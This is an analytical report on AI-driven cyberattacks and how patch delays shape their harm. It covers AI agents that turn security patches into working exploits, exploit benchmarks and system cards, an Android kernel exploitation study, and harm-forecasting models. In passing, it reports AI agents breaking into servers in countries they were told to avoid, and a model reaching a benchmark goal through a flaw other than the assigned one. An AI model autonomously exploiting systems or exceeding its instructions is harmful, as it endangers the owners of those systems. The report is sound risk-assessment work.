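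The criminals had planned a mass attack. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have stopped them. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the attackers' own errors probably got in the way, and that a patch followed. Faster installation could not have protected anyone before the patch existed. It helped that a defender discovered the exploit before the criminals had made much use of it. The flaw was also useful only to someone who already had a valid password, so the mass attack would have needed many stolen passwords.

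Google's November report describes nearly the opposite case. Google's researchers found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that an attacker had left open. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the tool monitored popular web applications for security updates, compared the code before and after each one, wrote an exploit for the flaw and launched it. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) stresses that no human took part in these steps. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had used the tool in real attacks.

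Such a tool depends on patches, so it can't exploit a machine that installs each update before the exploit is ready. Faisal estimates that this leaves hours to patch. That is enough for a web application that updates itself overnight, if the update comes out at the right time of day, but far too little for one that waits for a monthly maintenance window. A tool that watches for updates also removes the idle days in which PaperCut's customers could patch.

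Other groups still use AI to exploit flaws that have been public for longer. Cisco Talos describes a Chinese-speaking group that broke into many systems through publicly disclosed flaws, using AI to help write exploits, test them and troubleshoot. Ordinary patching would have closed many of these openings if patches were available.

### When small targets become worth attacking

Murphy and Stone expect cheap attacks to reach organisations that criminals used to ignore. The evidence for some of their premises is much better than for others.

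They start from the claim that many organisations are easy to break into, which is hard to dispute given the patching data described earlier. A UK government survey found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Even large companies can lose track of their machines. In March 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax told its staff to patch a flaw in Apache Struts, a component of its web applications. They fixed most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May, 68 days after the flaw was announced, and took records on about 148 million Americans.

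The next premise is that such organisations have mostly escaped because attacking them did not pay. An attack is worth launching when

chance of success × money gained > cost of the attack,

where the cost includes skilled labour and the risk of arrest. Suppose that an attack on a small firm has a 5% chance of earning $20,000, an expected gain of $1,000. A criminal whose time for the attack is worth $5,000 will leave the firm alone. If AI does the same work for $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences have not changed.

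The evidence for this premise is mostly indirect. Poorly defended organisations are more common than devastating attacks, and a shortage of attackers would explain the difference. But attackers may also hold back to avoid provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint gets harder as the number of attackers grows, and that attackers misjudge the damage they will do. The group behind the 2021 ransomware attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline said afterwards that it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

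The PaperCut campaign supports their reply in a way they did not foresee. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and most of the former Soviet republics. The agents broke into 20 servers in eight of those countries anyway, and GreyNoise does not know why. An attacker who lets agents choose the targets may therefore get into trouble with governments they wanted to avoid provoking.

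Murphy and Stone then argue that AI makes each attack easier and less risky, because it needs less supervision, lets less skilled people take part and makes attackers harder to identify. The 2026 cases support the first two points. GreyNoise describes hundreds of agents working at once. Moses describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, and presents this as an example of what unsophisticated attackers can now do. Talos also concludes that AI reduces the expertise attackers need.

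The claim about identification has less support so far. AI tools have left a good deal of evidence. GreyNoise could time the PaperCut attacker's steps to the second, and between 3 October and 5 November Amazon's decoys captured requests from criminals' AI agents that included the agents' working memory. Investigators learned a lot about how these attackers worked but less about who they were. More careful attackers may also be missing from the record.

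If attacks become cheaper, criminals can be expected to attack less valuable targets. The PaperCut victims look like the organisations Murphy and Stone had in mind. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers, charities and religious bodies for 21, and libraries and archives for 13, compared with six in finance and insurance. At one American high school, the attacker took control of the domain seven minutes after first getting in. However, GreyNoise thinks the concentration in education probably reflects who buys PaperCut. An indiscriminate attack on print-management software would hit many schools regardless of what the attack cost.

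It is also unclear whether attacks like this are profitable. If attacking each of the 395 organisations cost $100, the total would be $39,500. If the attacker could make money only from the 12 domain takeovers, each would have to earn about $3,300 to break even. That is a small ransom, so such attacks could plausibly be profitable even with a 3% success rate. But breaking into many machines doesn't guarantee a profit, and a campaign that earns very little can still do great harm. WannaCry's victims paid only about $250,000, roughly a dollar per infected computer, while Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at more than $4 billion.

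The last premise is that weak organisations will not improve in time. Murphy and Stone think that after a wave of attacks, many firms would compete for the same few specialists, and that replacing old systems takes years. Customers whose data is stolen bear part of the harm, so firms have less reason to pay for prevention. AI should help defenders too. An automatic inventory might have found the server that Equifax forgot, but Murphy and Stone point out that each company has to fit such a tool to its own network.

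They give less weight to the cheaper remedy of letting someone else do the patching, though they accept that slow organisations benefit when suppliers fix software for them. The PaperCut case shows how much this can matter. The company also sells a cloud version, but the victims GreyNoise reported were all running the program on their own servers. A school that cannot install an update in four days could pay a supplier to do it. Hospitals with old scanners and factories with old controllers rarely have that choice.

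### Exploitation's share of breaches

If attackers were exploiting more of the machines open to them, records of successful break-ins should show it. Verizon's 2026 report found that 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a flaw, up from 20% the year before. It reportedly attributes the rise more to patching failures than to AI.

If the number of breaches that began in other ways stayed the same, the rise in the share that began with an exploit means that the number of those breaches grew by about 80%. If the number that began with an exploit stayed the same, the number of other breaches must have fallen by about 44%. Such a large fall seems unlikely in a single year, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

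Slower patching can account for some of this growth. Interpolating between the points in the Qualys table for each year suggests that the average exposure of a known exploited flaw, over its first year in CISA's catalogue, rose by about a third between 2023–24 and 2024–25. If break-ins rose in proportion and nothing else changed, exploitation's share would have gone from 20% to about 25%. The rest of the rise would need another cause, such as more attackers, better exploits or a larger number of vulnerable machines. The estimate is rough because the flaws differ from year to year and attackers do not treat every exposed day alike, but it supports the emphasis on patching while leaving room for other causes.

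Verizon's data end in October 2025, before any of the campaigns described here. The jump from 20% to 31% therefore can't confirm that AI-run exploitation is now widespread, and Verizon's view that AI played a small part doesn't cover 2026.

Readers may not be able to answer the question from later editions either if they look only at this percentage. AI can also make fraudulent emails easier to write and stolen passwords quicker to try, and if every kind of attack doubled, exploitation's share would still be 31%. Murphy and Stone's argument is about who becomes a victim, so counting breaches at small organisations would test it better than looking at how attackers got in.

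## Whether capability benchmarks ignore the patch delay

A benchmark score is the share of test flaws that a model can exploit. The damage from the PaperCut campaign also depended on something no such score contains, namely how many schools and offices were still running the old version four days after the advisory. The argument that benchmarks ignore the patch delay runs as follows:

1. Benchmarks test models on targets that are unpatched and reachable, because the designers set them up that way.
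2. An attack does harm only if such targets exist in the real world when it comes.
3. The number of such targets varies widely between flaws and need not depend on how hard a flaw is to exploit.
4. A model with a higher score may therefore do less harm than one with a lower score.

### Targets that are vulnerable by design

The main exploit benchmarks supply an unpatched, reachable target. In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues run the old version of each program as a network service that the agent can reach. ExploitGym and ExploitBench also supply a vulnerable version. This is reasonable in a test of skill, because testing whether a model can exploit a flaw requires a machine that has the flaw.

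An old version may also be easier to attack than a single missing patch would suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, describes an ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw in Chrome's V8 engine, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to run its own code. OpenAI cites this as an example of how familiarity with old flaws may have inflated Astra's perfect score. A fully updated browser would have had neither flaw, so this method works only against browsers that are missing updates.

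Other benchmarks test whether a model can find new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one called FrontierCyber, whose 226 challenges use real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some of the challenges can be solved only by discovering a new flaw. Astra solved 86 of the 226, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

### Whether harm requires many unpatched machines

Patching a flaw stops exploits that depend on it, but many attacks don't need an unpatched flaw. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) based their evaluation on seven types of attack. These include phishing and denial of service (flooding a system with traffic), which can both work against fully patched systems.

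The number of vulnerable machines is also a poor predictor of targeted attacks. The group that attacked firewalls with PHP2Shell could reach about 19,000 of them but pursued only three. A spy who wants to enter one ministry cares only whether that ministry has patched. Counts of unpatched machines are most useful for predicting indiscriminate attacks, such as worms and mass break-ins.

### Task difficulty and the number of victims

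CyberBinGym sorts its tasks into three levels of complexity based on how hard it is to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw, how visible the crash is, and how complex the program and the patch are. The levels do not account for how many people use the program or how quickly they update it, and Wijayadi and colleagues note that the levels do not measure severity.

Products that are hard to exploit may get patches quickly or slowly. Chrome is a hard target that updates itself, so new exploits for it soon stop working on most machines. The kernel of an Android phone is also a hard target, but fixes take months to reach it. An abandoned router may be easy to exploit and never get a patch.

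The CyberBinGym results show how this could reverse a ranking. GPT-5.6 exploited 16 flaws that Claude Opus 5 did not, and Claude exploited two that GPT-5.6 did not. If each of those two flaws were unpatched on more than eight times as many machines as the average flaw among the 16, Claude's exploits would work on more machines in total. Real differences can be far larger. The PaperCut attacker broke into 440 servers, while one flaw in the Qualys data affected more than 12 million laptops and desktops.

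This shows only that a reversal is possible. GPT-5.6's results varied so much between runs that a second attempt might have included the two flaws it missed.

A weaker model cannot do more harm than a stronger one if the stronger model exploits all the same flaws at least as quickly. The wider the gap between two models, the closer they are likely to come to meeting this condition. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test with 22 targets, Astra succeeded on ten and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Sol could do more harm only if its one success was a target that Astra missed and that ran on more machines than all ten of Astra's combined. Scores are therefore fairly reliable for comparing models that are far apart, but much less so for models with similar scores. Predicting the amount of harm requires further data.

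### Multiplying in the number of machines later

Forecasters can multiply a benchmark score, as a measure of skill, by the number of unpatched machines, but this works only if the benchmark's designers publish the result for each flaw. Suppose a benchmark has ten flaws, one open on a million machines and nine open on 10,000 each, for a total of 1.09 million. Two models each exploit one flaw and score 10%, but the first exploits the common flaw and the second a rare one. Multiplying the score by the total gives 109,000 machines for both models, while the true number is a million for the first and 10,000 for the second.

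The designers can also reply that their assumption is nearly true for slow patchers. With a mean patching delay of 144 days, 97% of machines still lack the patch after five days. As models get faster, the assumption becomes more accurate for fast patchers too. GPT-5.6 spent an average of 2.1 hours on each CyberBinGym task. If an attacker started at patch release and took that long, 98% of machines would still be unpatched even with a mean delay of five days. After four days, when the PaperCut attacker first broke in, 45% would be unpatched, so the attacker's starting date can matter more than the model's speed.

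When a model discovers a flaw itself, there is no patch to install. In OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system, the experts gave Astra no ideas. Astra took over the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took over the operating system within 12 hours. Even the most diligent owners were open to these attacks until the makers released fixes, at which point the patch delay mattered again.

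### A fast model and a more capable one

Suppose that model A can exploit 20% of flaws as soon as their patches come out, while model B can exploit 60% but needs 60 days. B scores three times as high on a benchmark without a time limit. For each exploited flaw, the average exposure is M × e^(−T/M), where M is the mean patching delay and T is the number of days between the patch and the exploit. Multiplying this by the share of flaws exploited gives the average over all flaws.

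| Mean patching delay | Model A: 20% on day 0 | Model B: 60% on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 144 days | 29 days | 57 days |
| 55 days | 11 days | 11 days |
| 5 days | 1 day | under 2 seconds |

B causes more exposure than A if the mean patch delay is longer than about 55 days. If the delay is shorter, A causes more, because most machines have the patch by the time B has its exploits.

Real populations include both fast and slow patchers, and a small share of slow ones can change which model causes more total exposure. If 3.5% of machines have a mean delay of 144 days and the rest have a mean of five days, both models cause about two days of exposure per machine. With any more slow machines, B causes more. The benchmark would then rank the models correctly by total exposure but wrongly by the danger to most owners, who patch quickly.

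A benchmark's time limit can also change the ranking. If the test stopped after one day, A would still score 20% but B would score zero. The limit is therefore an unstated assumption about how long attackers have before owners patch. ExploitGym's original limit of two hours was shorter than real patching speeds justify. The PaperCut attacker took almost four hours to reach the first victim, and hundreds of other servers were still unpatched the next day.

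Current models usually succeed or fail within hours or days, so they are closer to model A than to model B. But even a fast model could involve a 60-day delay if attackers have to wait that long for access to it.

### Overstating and understating the danger

A high benchmark score overstates the danger to systems that update themselves. Astra's 100% on ExploitBench comes from 41 flaws that were already public, and exploits for them don't work against a browser with current updates. The ability to write such exploits still matters when the next flaw becomes public, but only for the days or weeks until most users have the fix.

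For abandoned devices, the same score understates the danger. If a router stays in use for five years after its last update, it is exposed for about 1,800 days to an exploit written at the start of that period. That is more than 350 times the average exposure when the mean patching delay is five days and the exploit is ready on day 0, but either exploit would count as one success on a benchmark. Attackers can also keep trying to break into such a device long after a test would have been recorded as a failure.

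Benchmark scores also don't measure how many times an attacker can reuse an exploit. A success in CyberBinGym means taking over one server, whereas the PaperCut attacker used the same exploit against hundreds.

### Aftershock: exploits and patch delays for the same flaws

*Aftershock*, published in November 2026 by Kareem Shehada and Zhiyun Qian of the University of California, Riverside, measured both how well a model exploited a set of flaws and how long phones stayed vulnerable to them. Shehada and Qian started with Linux kernel flaws that became public between January 2024 and September 2026 and narrowed them down in stages.

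| Stage | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Public Linux kernel flaws | 10,301 |
| Possibly relevant to ordinary Android apps | 1,233 |
| May corrupt or leak memory | 612 |
| Present and apparently reachable in a particular Android kernel | 152 |
| Triggered by the agent from an ordinary app | 38 |
| Exploited to gain full control | 17 |

The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and started from the public Linux fix with a budget of $1,250 per flaw. It developed each exploit on a virtual phone. A separate program then installed the finished app on a fresh virtual phone that had normal defences on and that the agent could not inspect. The exploit counted only if it gained full control and read a protected secret.

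The 17 exploited flaws are 45% of those the agent triggered, 11% of those it tried to trigger and 0.17% of the initial set. Benchmark scores are like the first percentage, because designers usually select flaws they know how to trigger. A forecaster needs the number of usable exploits over a given period, which here is about one every two months.

Successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and cost a median of $321. Including screening and failed attempts, the cost was $1,692 per exploit. The median exploit worked in nine out of ten trials. The agent adapted exploits for nine of the flaws to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones running old firmware, and succeeded in 12 of 14 attempts.

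The agent adapted all 17 exploits to a newer version of the same kernel branch at a median cost of $12, and to a neighbouring branch at a median cost of $33. A benchmark that counts one success per flaw does not measure this ability to reach more devices for little extra money.

Shehada and Qian measured patch delays by tracing when fixes for the exploited flaws reached the two Pixel models. The median delay of 181 days comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone. Another nine combinations were still unpatched when the study ended, after a median of at least 154 days, so counting them would probably lengthen the typical delay.

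Patching took about 300 times as long as writing an exploit, so a faster model would hardly have increased exposure. Even additional exploits might have added little. According to Shehada and Qian, the 17 flaws together cover the entire period they studied for each phone, from its launch to October 2026, so an attacker could have had continuous access by switching from one flaw to the next. Adding up the exposure from each flaw would count many days more than once.

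The study does not establish how many phones were in danger. The attacker first needs the owner to install a malicious app, and the 181 days end when Google releases the firmware, not when owners install it. The delays may also differ on other makers' phones.

### Real-world risk and attack costs

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make a broader version of the complaint. They divide risk assessment into identifying a danger, estimating how often it will occur and estimating its consequences. A capability benchmark covers the first step and part of the second. To estimate frequency, they would also ask whether AI makes an attack cheaper, easier to scale, easier to carry out or harder to detect. To estimate consequences, they ask who would use the capability, whether it allows new kinds of attack and whether it lets more people attack. They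 do not list the patch delay, but the number of unpatched machines would fit under consequences.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested their approach by asking three chatbots 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. The models answered at least 90% of them and were right between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nevertheless rated the risk as moderate, because the help did not allow attacks on a much larger scale or let complete beginners carry out attacks.

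That judgement applied to the chatbots of the time. The paper warned that open-source tools for automating the later stages of an attack would raise the risk considerably. The PaperCut attacker has since automated such stages with an open-weight model.

They also discuss the reply that benchmarks give early warning, since nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. They accept that their list is incomplete but argue that researchers still have to set priorities. The PaperCut campaign strengthens the case for early warning, because models had already shown substantial ability on exploit benchmarks months before it, while an assessment based on how attackers used AI in early 2025 would have been reassuring.

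Rodriguez and colleagues focus on the attacker and propose tracking how AI changes the resources needed for each stage of an attack, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. Their measures are the time a task takes, the success rate, the skill required and how easily the attacker can repeat the task against other targets. They selected the attacks to track partly from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The model they tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 challenges. That result is out of date, but the method still applies.

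The cost of writing an exploit is closer to an attacker's real incentives than a success rate is, but it leaves out how many machines the exploit can open. Patching reduces that number without changing the cost of writing the exploit. An exploit that costs $1,692 works out at under $4 per server if it opens 440 servers, and at the full $1,692 if only one is left. The DeepMind benchmark already weights attack techniques by how common they are in real attacks, and it could also weight known flaws by how many machines remain open to them.

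### OpenAI's thresholds and system card

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It rates a model Critical if, for example, the model can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help. Both thresholds describe what a model can do. "Operationally relevant" may imply that real targets exist, but the definition doesn't include how many machines are affected or how quickly they are patched.

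This is a reasonable choice for the Critical threshold, because owners have no patch to install against a zero-day. It is harder to defend for the High threshold. WannaCry and the PaperCut campaign both used flaws with public patches, and the damage a model could do through similar attacks depends heavily on how many owners have installed the patches.

The Astra system card describes three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against a widely used system, disruption of industrial controllers or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international finance. For each, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs. Patching speed is relevant to the first two, since a worm that exploits a flaw with an available patch spreads only through machines that haven't installed it, and industrial controllers are slow to get updates.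 But the card's sections on cyber capabilities and threats give no patching rates and mention unpatched systems only as a reason to withhold details of the flaws Astra found.

The card's account of threats and safeguards summarises an internal report, which may treat the subject more fully. OpenAI's approach may also change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026. These documents do not show how other developers treat patch delays.

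### What a delay-aware evaluation would report

An evaluation that took the patch delay into account would report how quickly and cheaply a model produces exploits, how many machines are still vulnerable when it does, and how much the same model helps defenders. *Aftershock* gives some of these figures for Android.

| Quantity | Figure in *Aftershock* |
|---|---|
| Time per successful exploit | median of 14.3 agent-hours |
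| Cost per exploit, including failures | $1,692 |
| Time until the fix reaches the device | median of 181 days, from eight cases |
| Machines still unpatched and reachable | not counted |
| Speed-up of patching from the same model | not measured |

Benchmarks should report time and cost for each flaw, so that others can combine these figures with patching data. The figures should include failed attempts, because an attacker cannot know in advance which attempts will succeed. In *Aftershock*, 72% of all spending went to the 21 flaws that the agent triggered but did not exploit.

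The number of machines still unpatched is the hardest to obtain, since the Qualys and Bitsight data are both incomplete. Where no count exists, an evaluation could report the exposure a model would cause at several standard patching delays. For GPT-5.6 in CyberBinGym, mean delays of 5, 30 and 144 days would give about 1, 6 and 29 days of exposure per machine, averaged over the 100 flaws. Readers could then choose the delay closest to that of the systems they care about.

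If owners take 30 days on average to patch, a model that produces exploits 14 hours after the patch instead of on day 30 raises average exposure from 11 days to 29. To bring exposure back to 11 days, owners would have to patch in under 12 days on average, about 2.6 times as fast. An evaluation could report how much of that speed-up the same model provides.

Current reports on defensive uses mostly describe completed tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) presents tools that find flaws and write patches for browsers, network equipment and operating systems. The system card reports that Astra completed all the test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws when given the permissions OpenAI grants vetted defenders. Exposure falls when users' machines get the fix sooner, and neither source shows how many days sooner that happens.

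*Aftershock* suggests that a model could save time after a patch exists by flagging urgent fixes. Only three of the 17 exploited flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins, so Google may not have recognised some of the other fixes as urgent. Fixes for two widely publicised flaws reached Pixel firmware a median of 96 days after a corrected Android kernel became available, compared with 161 days for the others. This compares only three cases with five, so publicity may not explain the difference. A phone maker could test whether flagging helps by having a model flag urgent fixes for only some of its phones and comparing how long the fixes take to arrive.

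## How patch delays should enter forecasts

Exploit times and counts of unpatched machines do not give the damage to expect. That also depends on how many flaws come out, how often attackers strike and what each success costs the victim. A forecaster can multiply these quantities together:

expected yearly harm = flaws disclosed × share that get a working exploit × machines affected per flaw × exposure in days × attacks per exposed machine per day × success rate × loss per success

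Patch delays enter through exposure. The evidence for the different terms is very uneven.

| Term | Best evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | CVE records, makers' monthly releases | Counted |
| Share with a working exploit | Recorded attacks, exploit experiments | Partly measured |
| Machines affected | Scanners such as Qualys and Bitsight | Partly measured |
| Exposure | Patching curves and an assumed exploit date | Patching measured, exploit date mostly guessed |
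| Attacks per exposed machine | Decoy machines, single campaigns | Mostly guessed |
| Success rate | Expert judgement, single campaigns | Mostly guessed |
| Loss per success | Surveys of victims | Rough, and poor for rare disasters |

In an invented example, makers disclose 1,000 flaws in a year, 5% get a working exploit, and each flaw affects 100,000 machines. Owners take 30 days on average to patch and exploits appear on day 5, so exposure averages 25 days. An exposed machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked each day, one attack in ten succeeds, and each successful attack costs $50,000. Expected harm is then $62.5 million a year.

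| Change to the example | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| None | $62.5 million |
| Exploits appear on day 1 | $72.5 million |
| Twice as many flaws | $125 million |
| Twice as many flaws, exploits on day 1, patching slows to 45 days | $220 million |
| The same, but only 2.5% of flaws get an exploit | $110 million |

The last two rows show why a forecaster cannot change one term and hold the rest fixed. When more flaws are discovered, owners have more patches to install, so patching can take longer. The share of flaws that attackers use can also fall. In Garrity's data for the first half of 2026, that share fell by roughly a quarter because disclosures grew much faster than exploited flaws. Loss per success can fall too, as in the PaperCut campaign, where the attacker broke into more servers than they followed up on.

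If the guessed attack rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the harm estimate will be too, even with good patching data. The formula is more useful for estimating how much harm would change if exploits came sooner or owners patched faster, because terms that stay the same cancel out.

### When finding a flaw reduces harm

The formula treats every disclosed flaw as a source of harm, but disclosure also stops anyone from using the flaw as a zero-day. Whether disclosure prevents more harm than it causes depends on how fast the owner patches.

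By the exposure figures worked out earlier, an owner who takes 5 days on average to patch is exposed for 39 days to a zero-day and for 4 days to a patched flaw with an exploit on day 1. For an owner who takes 144 days on average, the figures are 178 and 143 days. Disclosure therefore lowers the fast patcher's expected exposure if attackers were at least a tenth as likely to find the flaw themselves as they are to exploit the patch. For the slow patcher, the threshold is four fifths.

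These thresholds assume that the maker patches a zero-day 34 days after attacks begin. If attackers can use it unnoticed for 312 days, as in the 2012 study, the thresholds drop to about 1% and 31%. The slow patcher still gains much less from the same discovery. A programme that finds thousands of old flaws can make prompt patchers safer and slow ones less safe.

### A published model of AI cyber risk

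*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first systematic attempts to put numbers into such a formula. The team, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, they estimated yearly harm as the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

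The fullest example is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, where the attacker gets in through a flaw in a public-facing application. In the model, 10 criminal groups without AI each make 200 attempts a year. To succeed, an attempt must pass nine steps, shown here with their chances of success: getting in (60%), running malicious code (50%), gaining higher privileges (70%), exploring the network (85%), spreading through it (65%), collecting files (90%), keeping a channel to the outside (90%), sending the files out (85%) and encrypting the machines (80%). The chance of passing all nine is the product of these, 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the total is 10 × 200 × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

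Much of this is informed guesswork. The number of groups could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 40, and it rests on a chain of assumptions about how many of some 700 ransomware affiliates are large enough, attack firms of this size and use this method. As a check, Murray and colleagues scale the model's ransom income up to all affiliates and get $600 million, near a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This check supports the product of the model's terms but not their individual values, since half as many groups making twice as many attempts would give the same income.

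To account for AI, the researchers asked how each term would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them, but only for the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. They then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a spread of outcomes.

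Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The two decreases are probably weak evidence about real attackers, because they arose partly from the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high values. No single term explained the increases across scenarios.

For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts estimated the most likely harm at $103 million a year with the AI of that time (range $9 million to $1.7 billion) and $196 million with a model that solves both benchmarks (range $30 million to $2.9 billion). The human experts expected much larger increases, in places by more than a factor of ten. The paper presents the numbers as illustrations, not as a forecast.

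### Where patching enters the model

This model has no separate term for patching. An attempt begins only after the attacker has found a firm with a vulnerable application, so the 60% chance of getting in is already conditional on a missing patch. Slow patching also helps justify the 70% chance of gaining higher privileges, because attackers often use known flaws for that step. Otherwise, the paper cites slow patching only to show that victims are plentiful, noting a British estimate that 10% of devices may lack a patch four months after its release.

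The number of attempts depends mainly on labour. Murray and colleagues estimate that an attempt takes about five days of one person's work, so a group of ten, with six attacking, could manage about 150 a year. They settle on 200 after considering other evidence. If firms patched twice as fast, attackers in the model would still find 200 targets and do the same damage.

Assuming that a group makes a few hundred attempts a year was reasonable when people did the work. The PaperCut attacker used AI agents to break into 395 organisations in two days. One of the model's groups, making 200 attempts a year with a 60% chance of success on each, would need more than three years to break into that many. Even the upper estimate for attackers with much better AI was only 712 attempts a year.

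A better version would set the number of attempts to the attackers' capacity or the number of vulnerable targets they can reach, whichever is smaller. If 10,000 firms are vulnerable, halving that number doesn't reduce attacks by a group that can make only 200 attempts, but it halves attacks by a group that could make 50,000. Patching therefore matters more to forecasts as AI removes attackers' shortage of labour.

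The model also leaves out defenders' responses and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Both choices raise its estimates. Restricting access has been the main way to give defenders more time.

### The defenders' head start

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to selected organisations, instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations.

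Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical within a month. Companies that control their own code could fix flaws quickly. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

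Open-source projects patched flaws far more slowly. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 62% as serious, so the raw count overstates the number of serious flaws in the harm formula. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked for slower disclosure because they could not keep up.

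Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, which presumably counts only flaws that have already been patched. It also noted that most reports were recent and that maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, so it expected many more patches soon.

The first of those explanations has since weakened. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes a total of 1,596 disclosed open-source flaws of all severities as of 22 May, 97 of them patched. Five months into the project, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes. By then, maintainers had known of the original 1,596 flaws for more than the usual 90 days, yet even if all 202 fixes were for those flaws, only 13% of them had been patched. The true share may be higher if some fixes were unannounced.

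In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found something "fishy" in the May data and objected that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic withheld them because users need time to install the patches. Without the details, outsiders can't check how important the unfixed flaws are.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The head start ends when attackers get a similar model that nobody supervises. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long this takes by finding which older closed model performs about as well as a new open-weight one. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

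The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a Claude model from February. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model from November 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, reports a similar figure for a later GLM model.

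The gap looked wider for exploit writing. In July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading closed models averaged 20. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

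AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by November the open-weight Kimi model had matched Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the head start that began in April lasted about seven months on this kind of task. The head start may be longer for writing browser exploits, which the simulated networks do not measure in the same way.

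Seven months is shorter than past trends implied. Epoch AI had estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. On that trend, other closed models would have caught up around November 2026, and open-weight models about six months later.

Attackers also don't have to wait for an open-weight copy of the best model. Exploiting a flaw after its patch is released can take far less skill than finding it did, and the PaperCut attacker used a weaker DeepSeek model to work from a patch. The group behind the PHP2Shell firewall attacks had Claude Code on its systems.

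### Machines still open when the head start ends

If a patch comes out D days into a head start of H days, owners have H − D days to install it. With exponential patching and the 87-day half-life that Moody's found for known exploited flaws,

share of machines still open = 2^(−(H − D)/87).

| Patch released | Open after 120 days | Open after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| On the first day | 38% | 19% |
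| On day 30 | 49% | 24% |
| On day 60 | 62% | 30% |
| On day 90 | 79% | 38% |

The top row is the most favourable case, in which the maker already has the patch when the head start begins. In practice, someone first has to find the flaw, check it and write the fix. If the head start is four months and the fix takes 90 days, owners have only a month to install it.

The half-life may also be too short. Owners patch known exploited flaws faster than others, and a newly found flaw has no known attacks. With Moody's 107-day half-life for such flaws, the top row becomes 46% and 26%.

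A long tail of slow patching raises the later figure most. Suppose that 60% of machines have a patching half-life of 41 days and 40% have one of 600 days. Half of the machines are still unpatched after 87 days, 43% after 120 days and 33% after 210. The three months between day 120 and day 210 help much less than the exponential curve suggests.

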